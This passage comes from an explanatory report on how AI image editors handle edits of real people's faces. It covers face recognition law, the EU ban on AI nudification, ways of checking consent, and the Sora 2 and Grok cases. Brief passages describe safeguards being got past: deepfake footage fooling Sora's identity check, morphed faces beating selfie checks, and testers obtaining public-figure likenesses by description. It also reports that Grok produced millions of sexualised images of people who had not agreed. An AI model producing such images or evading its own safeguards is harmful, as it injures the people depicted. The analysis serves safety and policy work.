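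An editor that can recognise strangers can also expose them. A user could upload a photograph of a woman on a train and ask for a poster with her name on it. Even if the editor never gives a name, a user may infer that someone has enrolled for protection when the editor refuses a harmless-looking edit of their face but allows the same edit of another. An abusive former partner could use the editor to check whether their victim has enrolled. The editor can limit this by giving the same refusal message whatever the reason, and by checking the list of enrolled people only for edits it often refuses anyway.

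### When a photograph becomes biometric data

In the EU, an ordinary photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, but it isn't automatically biometric data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses that term only for data that come from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural traits and can uniquely identify that person or confirm their identity. Computing an embedding from the colleague's portrait to find out who she is would produce biometric data, but storing the portrait or detecting that it contains a face normally would not. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

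The consent of the people on the list is not enough. The 2020 guidelines on video devices from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, describe a hotel that uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have all agreed, but the board considers the system unlawful unless every other guest it scans has agreed too. An editor that scans every upload for a few enrolled faces seems to need the same consent from everyone it scans. A one-to-one check of a user's selfie is easier to justify, though the editor would still compute the colleague's embedding if the user uploaded her portrait instead.

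Lawmakers may narrow what counts as personal data. According to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), the European Commission has proposed that information should not be personal data for a company that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. The EU's data-protection bodies objected in February 2026 that this would shrink the law's scope. The article, by a law firm, broadly supports the proposal but points out that a company can single people out and affect them without knowing their names. If the proposal became law, a company whose editor has no face recognition could more easily argue that a stranger's portrait is not personal data in its hands. That argument would be harder to make for a company whose editor has a large face list, because the list gives it the means to identify people.

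In the United States, the best-known rules are in the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. Before a company collects a scan of a person's face geometry, it must tell them in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep it, and get their written authorisation. Photographs are exempt. People can sue over violations. Facebook users in Illinois won a $650 million settlement, as Courthouse News reports, and a man who had never used Facebook brought a separate case.

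Clayton Zellmer's friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook scanned them to suggest whom to tag. As Judge Nelson (2024) describes in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Facebook turned each face into an embedding, which it called a face signature, and compared it only with the stored templates of the uploader's friends who had switched recognition on. It deleted the signature at once, whether or not it found a match.

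The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the law protects people who have no relationship with the company, rejecting the lower court's view that requiring consent from strangers would be absurd. Zellmer still lost because, on the evidence before the court, nobody could identify a person from a face signature, and the judges concluded that a scan that can't identify anyone isn't a "biometric identifier".

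The ruling somewhat lowers the legal risk for an editor that computes the colleague's embedding, finds no match and deletes it, but much less for one that keeps her embedding or has her on a list. The same court had earlier treated Facebook's stored templates of its users as the harm the law was written to prevent. A company would therefore be unwise to build even a list of public figures from Illinois without their written authorisation. The judges also relied heavily on a Facebook product manager's account of the technology, which another plaintiff might contest with better evidence. Williams points out in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Could Lower BIPA Risk but Threat Remains* that Illinois courts don't have to follow the decision.

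Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Such scraping is the only practical way for an editor to build a list of nearly everyone, so the ban leaves no practical way to match against everyone. The Commission's guidelines distinguish untargeted scraping from collecting pictures of specific people, so the ban doesn't rule out a list of named public figures, though the GDPR still applies to such a list.

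### What companies do

Companies that use face recognition mostly limit it to short lists of people and narrow purposes. Scenario looks for well-known people's faces in reference images for Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, two ByteDance video models. If it finds one, the job fails with the message "Detected likeness to public figure(s)". Scenario says it runs this check itself before sending anything to the model's provider, so the check may not apply to people who use Seedance elsewhere. Its help page advises users to replace the photograph with an AI-generated portrait. That avoids many matches, but the portrait could still depict a real private person, whom a check for famous faces would miss.

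Meta uses face recognition to detect scam advertisements that use a celebrity's face. Its system first checks whether an advertisement looks suspicious, and only then compares the faces in it with public figures' profile pictures. Meta says it deletes the advertisement's facial data after the comparison. When it brought the system to the EU and the UK in 2025, it asked public figures there to opt in. An image-editing model could likewise judge the requested edit first, and search for the face only if its answer depends on the result.

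YouTube's likeness detection, which it began opening to creators in its partner programme in October 2025, uses a list of people to protect. A creator joins by submitting an identity document and a video selfie. YouTube then looks for videos in which AI may have altered or generated the creator's face, and the creator reviews the results and can ask for a video's removal. False matches are fairly harmless because the person who knows the face best checks each one. An image-editing model has to answer the user within seconds, so it can't wait for the person pictured to review the request.

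Assistants that can see pictures usually decline to name people from their faces. Anthropic's developer documentation states that Claude refuses to name people in images. System prompts Anthropic published in 2024 told the model to behave as if it were completely face-blind, though it could still use a name badge or a caption. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies prohibit face recognition databases built without the consent of the people in them, and its system card for o3 and o4-mini reports tests of whether the models refuse to identify people. These rules govern what an assistant tells the user, and the model may still be able to recognise the face.

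### Models that recognise faces without a list

A model that has learned from billions of captioned pictures can recognise many celebrities without being given a list of them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes using this ability to test whether the image generator produced public figures. A classifier found the pictures with faces, GPT-4 with vision then labelled whose faces they were, and people reviewed the labels. When given 500 prompts that asked for public figures, an early version produced one in 2.5% of its pictures, and the version with the launch safeguards produced none.

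That result depends on whom GPT-4 and the reviewers could recognise. They might have mistaken a politician known only in one small country for a stranger. In a later study by Kramer and colleagues, ChatGPT refused to redraw an unnamed photograph of Tom Hanks, which also suggests that some part of the system had recognised him, though that part could have been a separate face check.

If an image editor relies on the model's own ability to recognise people, the developer has no separate file of face embeddings to build, leak or hand over. The model can also use the rest of the picture, such as a podium with a presidential seal. But the developer gives up much of the control that comes with a list, which has a known set of people, a cut-off for matches and a measurable rate of false matches, and from which names can be deleted. What a model has learned about faces is spread through its parameters,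 so it is hard to establish whom it can recognise or to remove someone who objects. It may recognise a private person whose captioned photographs were in the training data, and it may also confidently name a person whose face was not in that data.

The law is uncertain, but the lack of a face database is unlikely to settle the question. The GDPR's definition of biometric data concerns processing that can uniquely identify someone, and doesn't mention a database. Meta won against Zellmer because the evidence in that case showed that its face signatures could not identify him. A company whose model can name people from their faces could not easily make the same argument, although it could argue that the model doesn't scan face geometry as the Illinois law uses the term.

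A model can still use its own recognition of a face as a reason for caution. If a user asks to turn a photo into a realistic crime scene and the model recognises a politician in it, the model can be more careful with the edit without telling the user who the politician is. Ignoring what it recognised would make the politician easier to defame without restoring anyone's privacy. The model should not treat an unrecognised face as evidence that the person isn't real, because it has probably never seen a private person such as a colleague. For such a person, it has to rely on what the edit would show and on whatever evidence it can get that they agreed.

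## Consent: what the law requires and how it can be checked

An image editor that cannot identify the person in a picture can still check for evidence that the person consented to the edit. In the EU, consent now determines whether it is lawful to edit a picture so that it realistically shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in sexual activity. The legal standard for consent is high, and a user's claim that the person agreed does not meet it.

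### The EU's ban on intimate edits

After users of xAI's Grok made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to ban AI systems that produce such pictures without the person's consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It covers providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use one. The AI Act does not count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers, so a user at home who makes a fake nude of a colleague is mainly a matter for criminal law.

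Much of the detail is in recital 12, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own.

According to the recital, a picture is realistic if it shows the person's face or body in a credible, real-life manner. The setting may be absurd and the body need not match the person's real one, but the body cannot be cartoonish or physically impossible. A believable nude of the colleague on Mars would therefore count, even if the model had invented everything below her neck.

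The recital lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It excludes partial nudity that reveals none of these, so the ban does not cover most swimsuit edits of the colleague, although it might cover one that puts her in a thong. An editing model that refused only what the ban covers would put her in an ordinary bikini for anyone who asked. The ban does not affect people's rights to their own image under national law, so she might still have a claim against whoever made the picture. A developer also has ordinary moral reasons to refuse such edits.

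The new article does not define "identifiable". The GDPR test counts every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. If regulators apply the same test here, the colleague is identifiable because her workmates know her face. The ban does not normally cover a synthetic face, but it is less clear whether it covers one that resembles a real woman by accident.

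The person's consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover "that generation or manipulation". These words come from data-protection law, where each has a fairly settled meaning:

- Consent is freely given if the person could refuse without suffering for it. An employee whose manager asks for the picture may not be in that position.
- It is specific if it covers this purpose and not just edits in general.
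- It is informed if the person knows what the picture will show and who is making it.
- It is unambiguous if the person does something that clearly signals agreement. The GDPR's recitals rule out silence and boxes that are already ticked.
- It is explicit if the person expressly states their agreement, for example in writing.

Only the person depicted can give this consent. The colleague may be consenting if she ticks a box that describes the edit, but a user who ticks a box about her is only claiming that she consented.

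The ban also excludes edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the nature of a sexual act. The recital's examples are a new background, a text heading, and more contrast or brightness. Suppose a user uploads a nude photograph of a former partner. The ban covers removing a black bar across the body but not brightening the photograph. The editor can tell these edits apart without knowing who is in the photograph, by comparing what is visible before and after. Brightening it may still be harmful, because the former partner may never have agreed to the photograph and the user may be preparing it for publication, so a developer can reasonably refuse both edits.

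### What the developer has to do

An image-editing model can't observe consent, and the regulation does not make a provider liable for every picture made without it. A provider breaks the ban in two cases. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The second is when the system can foreseeably and reproducibly make such material without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and correct misuse.

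The second case matters for a general image editor, because a model that can redraw clothes can usually redraw a body without them. Recital 12 suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report it. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The European Union does not specify how much reduction is sufficient, so a developer has to choose a threshold and be ready to defend it. The standard will also rise as better safeguards appear, and the provider has to respond if users find a way round a filter.

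The recital adds a stricter expectation for systems intended to make intimate pictures, which is that their safeguards should include means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent. This means getting consent from that person and being able to show afterwards that they gave it and what they consented to.

Most developers can avoid this by refusing all realistic nudity of photorealistic people, whoever asks. That would also block a small group of users with good reasons, such as a patient who wants to see how a breast might look after reconstruction. The recital mentions medical simulations as a lawful use when the patient consents, so a clinic could offer that edit through a specialised tool that checks consent, even if general editors refuse it.

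In an April position paper on the proposed ban, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated decisions, called for a mandatory consent request for depicting real people. The final text contains no such general duty. A duty covering every edit would have required the editor to ask about each passer-by in a holiday snapshot.

The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so developers do not yet have its final interpretation. Early compliance was poor. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that most of the biggest "nudifier" sites, which undress people in photographs, were still accessible in at least two EU countries that day. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026), published the same day, describes a typical sign-up in which the first few pictures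 are free and the user needs only an e-mail address, which is no evidence that the person in the picture agreed.

The European Commission is also pressing the services through which people find nudifier apps, and has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the apps from spreading.

### How other laws handle doubt

In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief in their consent, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a comparison of national laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly. The Act also covers asking someone else to create one. The offence therefore depends partly on what the user believed. Because the belief has to be reasonable, a user who honestly but carelessly assumed that a friend wouldn't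 mind could still be guilty, while one deceived by a convincing message forged in the friend's name might not be.

This test suits a court, which can examine the messages between two people and hear from both of them. An image-editing model has a few seconds and only the user's account. It can't establish whether the user's belief is reasonable without asking what the belief is based on, and the user may lie. Suppliers of tools face separate rules. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which police received in October, gives guidance on new offences covering these tools.

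The US Take It Down Act of 2025 mainly covers publication. It criminalises knowingly publishing certain intimate pictures without consent, including "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic picture. The Act defines an identifiable individual as someone who appears at least partly in the picture and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature is displayed in connection with it. A recognisable birthmark can therefore make someone identifiable even if their face is cropped out.

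Since May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. This largely solves the problem of not knowing whether the picture shows a real person, because that person comes forward. But the victim first has to find out about the picture, and the rule doesn't help an editing model, which has to decide before the picture exists.

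Minnesota's law on nudified images applies regardless of consent. In force from 1 August 2026, it prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an intimate body part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the ban without mentioning any exception for people who agree. An image-editing model can easily apply such a rule because it has to judge only the two pictures and whether anyone could identify the person. But the rule also stops adults from making nude pictures of themselves.

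xAI sued on 27 July. Its main legal theory, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, is that the law is an overbroad restriction on speech, meaning that it prohibits a good deal of lawful expression along with the abuse. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI does not contest the state's interest in banning the distribution of AI nudes of real people without their consent. On that view, a ban that also covers people who do consent is an obvious target, although the state can reply that nobody can reliably check consent at the moment of generation.

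The courts have not settled the matter. The US Justice Department backed xAI in August (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, mostly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He wrote that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted more quickly (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI's appeal continues. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026), so it reveals little about how the judges view consent.

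Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the law had changed xAI's chatbot in Minnesota before the September ruling.

### Evidence of consent, from weakest to strongest

Suppose the user says the colleague has agreed to the swimsuit picture. An editor could accept several kinds of evidence for this.

| Evidence | Who provides it | What remains uncertain |
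|---|---|---|
| No objection | Nobody | Whether the person knows about the edit |
| A ticked box | The user | Whether the user is telling the truth |
| A signed release | Usually the user | Whether the signature is genuine and covers this edit |
| A live selfie that matches the picture | The user | Whether the camera feed is genuine, and whether anyone else in the picture agreed |
| Approval from the depicted person's own account | The depicted person | Whether the account is really theirs, and whether someone pressured them |

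Meta let its image generator, Muse Image, use people's public Instagram photographs unless they opted out. Silence is weak evidence of consent because it has many causes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 account holders would object if they understood the feature, and that 20 of them find the setting and opt out. Of the 980 who remain, 180 would still object. An editor that took their silence as agreement would have about an 18% chance of using an unwilling person's face, compared with 20% if it ignored the opt-outs.

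A checkbox at least requires the user to state that they have consent. Suppose 10,000 people request an edit, and 1,000 of them do not have the depicted person's consent. Each must respond to a checkbox labelled "I have this person's permission". Suppose 99% of those with consent tick it, and 90% of those without consent also tick it, because lying takes only one click.

| | Tick the box | Do not tick it |
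|---|---|---|
| With consent | 8,910 | 90 |
| Without consent | 900 | 100 |

Of the 9,810 people who tick the box, 900 have no consent, so a tick lowers the chance that consent is missing only from 10% to about 9.2%. The drop is small because people without consent tick the box almost as often as people with it (90% versus 99%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.91).

An empty box is more informative than a ticked one, since 100 of the 190 people who leave it empty (about 53%) have no consent. But few people leave it empty.

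The effect on decisions is just as small. If a wrongful edit is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, an editor that can't ask should refuse above a risk of about 4.8%. If it requires users to tick a box confirming consent, it can accept requests with a risk of up to about 5.2% before the tick, so the answer changes only for requests between those two figures. Even if only half of the people without consent would tick falsely, the risk among those who ticked would still be 5.3%.

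A check would bring a 10% risk down to the illustrative 0.1% limit for sexualised edits only if people with consent passed it about 111 times as often as people without consent. Even if everyone with consent passed, fewer than 1% of people without it could pass.

Photographers traditionally rely on a signed release, a document in which the model allows certain uses of the pictures and which the photographer keeps. If half of the users with consent could upload a release, and 5% of the others could produce a false one, the risk would fall from 10% to about 1.1%. That is much better than the box, but not enough for the sexualised edit. Forgery is also easy, since an image generator can draw a signature. And a genuine release signed in 2019 for a knitwear catalogue does not cover an AI edit that removes the model's clothes.

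Releases work better when the editor's developer has a continuing relationship with a business. A shop that uses real catalogue models could sign a contract with the developer, keep its releases on file and accept spot checks. The shop then has something to lose if a release is false.

With a live selfie, the editor compares the user's face with the face in the picture. It asks the user to turn their head or make another movement to show that the camera isn't pointed at a photograph. A match is strong evidence of consent, but the check only works for pictures of the user. A picture of a friend who has agreed to the edit will fail, just like a picture of someone who hasn't.

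An attacker can feed a deepfake into the check in place of the camera's picture. They can also blend their own face with the colleague's before uploading the portrait. Passport authorities have long worried about these "morphs", because one picture can match two people. The editor would accept the blend as the user's selfie, and the edited image might still look enough like the colleague to hurt her.

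Approval through the depicted person's own account is the only method in the table that gets consent directly from that person. The user submits the edit, and the editor sends the colleague the portrait, the instruction and perhaps a preview. The user receives nothing unless she approves. Her account has to be tied to her face, most likely through a live selfie when she enrols, so the method has the same weaknesses as that check. It is also slow and requires her to have an account.

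A request for consent can be unpleasant in itself. A colleague who is asked to approve a swimsuit picture of herself has been harassed, even if she declines. An image editor could accept requests only from people she has already approved, and let her block whole categories of edits in advance.

### What happened with Sora 2

OpenAI tried both the strong and the weak approach in one product. Its video generator Sora 2, launched with an app in September 2025, had a feature called cameo. People recorded a short video of themselves with sound, which OpenAI used to verify their identity and capture their likeness. They then chose who could put them into videos: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could see and remove any video with their cameo, including other people's drafts, and could withdraw their permission.

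The controls were good, but they depended on the first recording. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, reported within days of the launch that it had got past the identity check with footage of well-known people. The company had a commercial interest in that finding, but it illustrates how elaborate permissions can protect the wrong person if someone enrols a face that isn't theirs.

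At launch, Sora did not let users upload photographs of people to turn them into videos. In early 2026 OpenAI began to allow it if users attested that they had consent from the people shown. The company said it applied stricter safeguards to these videos. The change probably helped people who wanted to animate photographs of relatives, few of whom had recorded a cameo. But it replaced permission from the person depicted with the uploader's word, as a tick-box does, so most of the protection had to come from the stricter safeguards.

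OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app, so these controls are now mainly useful as an example. An image editor could make the same distinction, requiring verified permission for edits that could hurt someone and accepting a simple statement for other edits.

### What a ticked box can still do

Ticking a consent box is weak evidence that a particular user is honest, but it can remind well-meaning users that the consent of the friend in the picture matters. A specific statement, such as "Everyone whose body this edit changes has agreed to this change", works better than "I accept the terms" because the user can check whether it is true.

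The box could also deter a few people by stating that the edit may be a crime, since some of the perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed had acted on impulse. In the example, the box stopped 100 of the 1,000 users who had no consent. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect for image editors, and the real figure could be far smaller, especially once users have seen the box a dozen times.

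The clearest benefit comes if the colleague later discovers the picture, because the company then has a record of which account made the false statement and when. That record makes it harder for the user to claim a misunderstanding, and easier for the company to close the account or sue. MPR News reports that xAI has sued users whom it accuses of evading Grok's filters to make sexual images of people without their consent.

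A developer should not expect the consent box to protect the company equally well. The EU ban requires a provider to have safeguards that reliably prevent the material, and a box that nine in ten dishonest users tick falls far short of that. The developer may also be tempted to shift the blame to the user and loosen the filters, which would leave the colleague worse off than having no box.

### When consent runs out

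Because consent covers only a particular edit, a record of it should state which picture and which change the person approved, who may make the change, and when the consent expires. OpenAI let Sora users attach written restrictions to their cameos, such as not appearing in political videos. But such a restriction needs interpretation, because a video of someone giving a speech about potholes may or may not be political.

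US law similarly distinguishes making a picture from sharing it. Under a 2022 federal law that lets people sue over the disclosure of their intimate pictures, consent to the creation of a picture does not establish consent to its distribution. Proof that the colleague wanted the picture therefore does not show that she wanted the user to post it.

People may also change their minds. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. If the colleague withdraws, the editor can refuse further edits and delete its own copies, but it can't retrieve a picture the user has already downloaded. The editor should therefore require stronger evidence of consent when it will have less control over the picture after release. Permissions that expire after a few weeks would help people who forget what they allowed.

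In a group photograph, one person's consent does not cover the others. Suppose an edit changes five people and each, independently, has a 5% chance of not having agreed. The chance that at least one has not agreed is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Checking the photograph against a selfie of the user can also miss people who have not agreed. If the user is standing beside a colleague, the editor may find the user's face and treat the whole picture as the user's own. The editor should link each permission to one face and check that the edit changes only people who gave permission.

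Bystanders' consent matters less when the edit doesn't alter them. A user can have their own shirt recoloured without asking the other people in a group photo. But adding a fight in the background changes what viewers will believe about everyone in the picture.

Consent is irrelevant for sexualised pictures of children. The EU prohibits them separately, with no exception for consent. It exempts only activities such as criminal investigations and safety testing, where national law allows them. For harmless edits, a parent will usually decide, but the model can rarely verify that the user is the parent, so it is better to rely on the edit being harmless than on the claim of parenthood. Older children also deserve a say, because a fourteen-year-old may strongly object to a joke picture that a parent finds sweet.

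The dead can't consent to anything new. The GDPR does not cover them, and the new ban doesn't mention them. Its literal wording requires the consent of "that person", which would rule out every intimate edit of someone who left no permission, but it is unsettled whether a dead person counts as an identifiable natural person. In October 2025, after complaints about disrespectful Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request and let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same. Families of private people have no comparable route, but most of the edits they want, such as repairing a torn wedding photograph, need no proof of consent.

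### Does proof of consent create a new danger?

The company has to collect more information about the people involved to get better proof of consent. A blackmailer could use a list of who approved which intimate pictures, especially one that included selfies and perhaps identity documents. In July 2025, Tea, a safety app on which women warned each other about men they had dated, exposed about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted to verify their accounts.

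According to this objection, the check would also burden the wrong people. The colleague did not ask for the picture, yet she would have to give a company an image of her face to say no. People who use a pseudonym for good reasons would have to choose between their anonymity and the edit.

Other industries already keep such records, but their situation differs from an image editor's. US law has long required producers of sexually explicit material to check performers' identity documents and keep copies. Since 2021, Mastercard has required adult sites that accept its cards to have documented consent and proof of age and identity for the people shown. Those performers are paid and deal with one producer at a time, whereas an image editor would be collecting documents from ordinary people for a single picture.

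A more convincing reply is that the company could keep less data. It could compare the selfie with the portrait, delete the selfie and the face template, and store only the result, the date, the approved edit and a hash of the picture. Europe's data-protection regulators take a similar view of age checks in the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). They say platforms should avoid methods that identify users unambiguously, and should not permanently store people's ages solely on the basis of the duty to protect minors. It is harder to keep so little data for a consent check, because the company may have to prove consent years later, whereas a platform can delete someone's age once it has let them in.

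If the colleague then says she never approved the picture, a record that reads "match confirmed" does not help her much, because nobody can repeat the comparison without the selfie. The company could keep an encrypted copy for a fixed period and open it only in a dispute, but this would bring back a smaller version of the original risk. The right period depends on how soon people usually discover such pictures, and some take years.

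Not every request involves this trade-off. The colleague doesn't have to prove anything to refuse, because the editor can treat missing proof of consent as a refusal. People also shouldn't have to identify themselves to get a new background. A general editor that refuses all realistic nudity needs no consent records for it. Such records are hard to avoid only for a service that chooses to offer intimate edits, and that service can reasonably be expected to protect them.

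## Choosing a response to the request

An image-editing model usually has to respond without proof of consent, useful provenance data or knowledge of whose face is in the picture. It can do more than make the edit or refuse it. Some responses remove the harm from the finished picture, so it matters much less who the person is.

### Six possible responses

The simplest response is to edit as asked. This is appropriate whenever the edit would do little harm to a real person in the picture who had not agreed to it, as with changing the background, improving the lighting or repairing a torn print.

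The editor can also make the picture and label it as AI-made in visible words. This suits a realistic picture that would do only minor harm if someone believed it. A label isn't enough for a damaging picture, since many of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants were still swayed by a fake video despite a warning. People can also crop a label out. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes visible watermarks that moved around the frame of many videos and included the creator's name. A mark on a still picture can't move, so to resist cropping it has to cover something the user wants to keep.

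A safer version of the picture keeps what the user seems to want and leaves out the harmful part. Someone who wants a picture of a colleague at a crime scene for a birthday card might be happy with a film poster, which nobody would mistake for evidence. OpenAI trained the slower "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make such substitutions. When OpenAI tested both modes with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, 22.0% of the standard mode's pictures broke OpenAI's policies before filtering, compared with 6.7% of the thinking mode's.

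Substitution works badly for sexual requests, probably because the harmful part is usually what the user wants. In OpenAI's September test of Images 2.5, the main model answered about 90% of the political prompts with an acceptable picture, but only about 10% of the sexual ones. The filters blocked nearly all the rest.

If the user needs a realistic person but not this particular one, the editor can change the face so that it resembles nobody. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this technique to make training pictures for a model that was meant to unlearn Taylor Swift's appearance. A program found the singer's face, generated a synthetic one with the same pose, expression and lighting, and blended it into the original. The researchers kept only the results that no longer looked like her. An image editor would need a similar check, but it could compare the new face with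 the old one without a list of known people. A new face is useless to someone who wants their own likeness, and it may not hide a person's identity if a recognisable tattoo is still visible. The editor should also tell the user that it has changed the face.

Asking the user a question works best when the model can act on the answer in the picture it makes. For example, if it asks whether a film poster would do and the user says yes, it can draw the poster without checking whether the answer is true. Asking whether a colleague in the picture agreed to the edit is less useful, because the model has only the user's word.

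The model should refuse only when every version of the edit that the user would accept would be harmful. When it refuses, it should explain which part of the request is the problem, so that a user with a harmless purpose can change it.

### Twelve decisions

The examples are again the selfie, the colleague, the politician and the synthetic face, with the same three edits, but the editor now knows only what it could realistically find out.

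| | Change the background | Put the person in a swimsuit | Place the person at a crime scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie, with only the user's word for it | Edit, because the answer is the same for any face | Refuse, because anyone can type "this is me"; edit if a live selfie matches | Offer an obviously staged version, because the face may be someone else's; edit with a visible mark if a live selfie matches |
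| Colleague, unknown to the editor | Edit, because she loses little even if she didn't agree | Refuse, because nothing shows that she agreed | Offer a staged version or a new face, because her workmates might believe a realistic one |
| Politician, whom the model recognises | Edit, if the new place tells no false story | Refuse, because political criticism doesn't need it | Offer a staged version or a cartoon, which keeps the joke and drops the false evidence |
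| Synthetic face, labelled as AI-created with no earlier picture | Edit, and keep the label for the next editor | Refuse, because the label leaves too high a chance of a real likeness; offer a newly generated model | Edit with a visible mark, because the label makes a wrongful edit unlikely |

In nine of these cells, the editor responds as it would for any unknown adult. Evidence about the face changes the response only for the two riskier edits of a verified selfie and for the crime-scene edit of a face labelled as synthetic.

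A staged version can be acceptable when a realistic one isn't, even if the chance that the face belongs to a real, identifiable person is the same. The illustrative threshold for a realistic false scene was 1%, so a 5% chance would be too high. If an obvious film poster would do only four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the threshold rises to 20%, and a 5% chance is acceptable.

The poster may still hurt the colleague. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that users might bully someone with its generator in ways that only the victim would recognise. If the colleague had once been falsely accused of theft, a comic poster of her as a burglar could be cruel, and the model could not tell that from the picture. She would need a way to report the poster afterwards.

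Refusing the shop is likely to cause the most argument, because the shop really did invent its catalogue model. But a correctly labelled picture can still be a likeness of someone real. A newly generated model might also resemble someone by chance, but the user could not choose whom, so the editor would be of little use for humiliating a particular person.

### Two defaults for a photorealistic face

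An image-editing model can be designed to treat every photorealistic person as real and as not having consented. Alternatively, it can relax its rules when a detector, a label or the user's description suggests that the face is synthetic.

The strict design depends on whether a person looks photorealistic, which programs can judge far more reliably than whether a face is synthetic. A user also gains nothing by calling the colleague fictional, because the editor would apply the same rules to a photorealistic fictional character.

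An image-editing model can still make ordinary edits to a character it treats as real. For example, a comics artist can have it put the character in a winter coat and stand her in the rain, because the model would make the same edits to a photograph of a stranger.

Artists who work in crime, horror or erotica have a stronger complaint. They depict fictional characters being arrested, stabbed or undressed, which harms no real person. The strict design blocks realistic pictures of these scenes, though novelists write them every day. It also treats artists who preserve honest provenance data the same as those who strip it.

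Suppose all 10,000 uploads in the earlier example with Gemini 3.8 Flash came with requests for realistic false scenes. As before, a tenth of the uploads show synthetic faces, and 5% of the requests with real people are wrongful. The strict editor makes none of these pictures, so it wrongly refuses 9,550 requests, though some of those users would accept a staged version.

A relaxed editor that relied on Gemini's flags would edit 741 of the pictures, including 141 of real people. About 7 of these edits would be wrongful, and the strict editor would have wrongly refused the other 734. At a weight of 99, the 7 wrongful edits do about as much harm as 700 wrongful refusals, so the relaxed editor does slightly less harm overall than the strict one. At the weight of 999 used for sexualised edits, it does far more.

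That small advantage disappears once people adapt. If 30 abusive users got past the detector by first running a photograph through another generator, their pictures would do as much harm as almost 3,000 wrongful refusals, four times what the relaxed design saves. The user's word is even easier to fake, because once the model accepts "this is my original character" as grounds for an edit, abusive users will type it as readily as artists do.

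An image editor can help many artists without relying on their word that a character is fictional. If it generated the character from a text description, with no uploaded photograph, it can confirm this from its own log, which the user can't forge. It could then relax its rules for false scenes with that character. Some risk remains, because OpenAI reported in 2023 that testers of DALL·E 3 had obtained likenesses of public figures by describing them without naming them. The designer whose fictional Sanne de Vries began as a photograph of a friend would not qualify, and would have to start again from text or accept the strict rules.

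### Grok in January 2026

Grok has an account on X that users can ask to alter pictures in public posts. In late December 2025 many of them asked it to put people in bikinis. According to research by the detection company Copyleaks, reported by KEYT, the trend may have started with adult-content creators who wanted sexualised pictures of themselves for advertising. Almost immediately, other users made similar requests about women who had given no sign of agreeing, and the wording of a request was not enough to tell the two groups apart.

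Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Allowing only for sampling error, that total could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

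Neither estimate is a count of wrongful edits. The group did not examine the original photographs or prompts, or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its estimate of 3 million images therefore includes performers' pictures of themselves, and perhaps pictures of people who don't exist.

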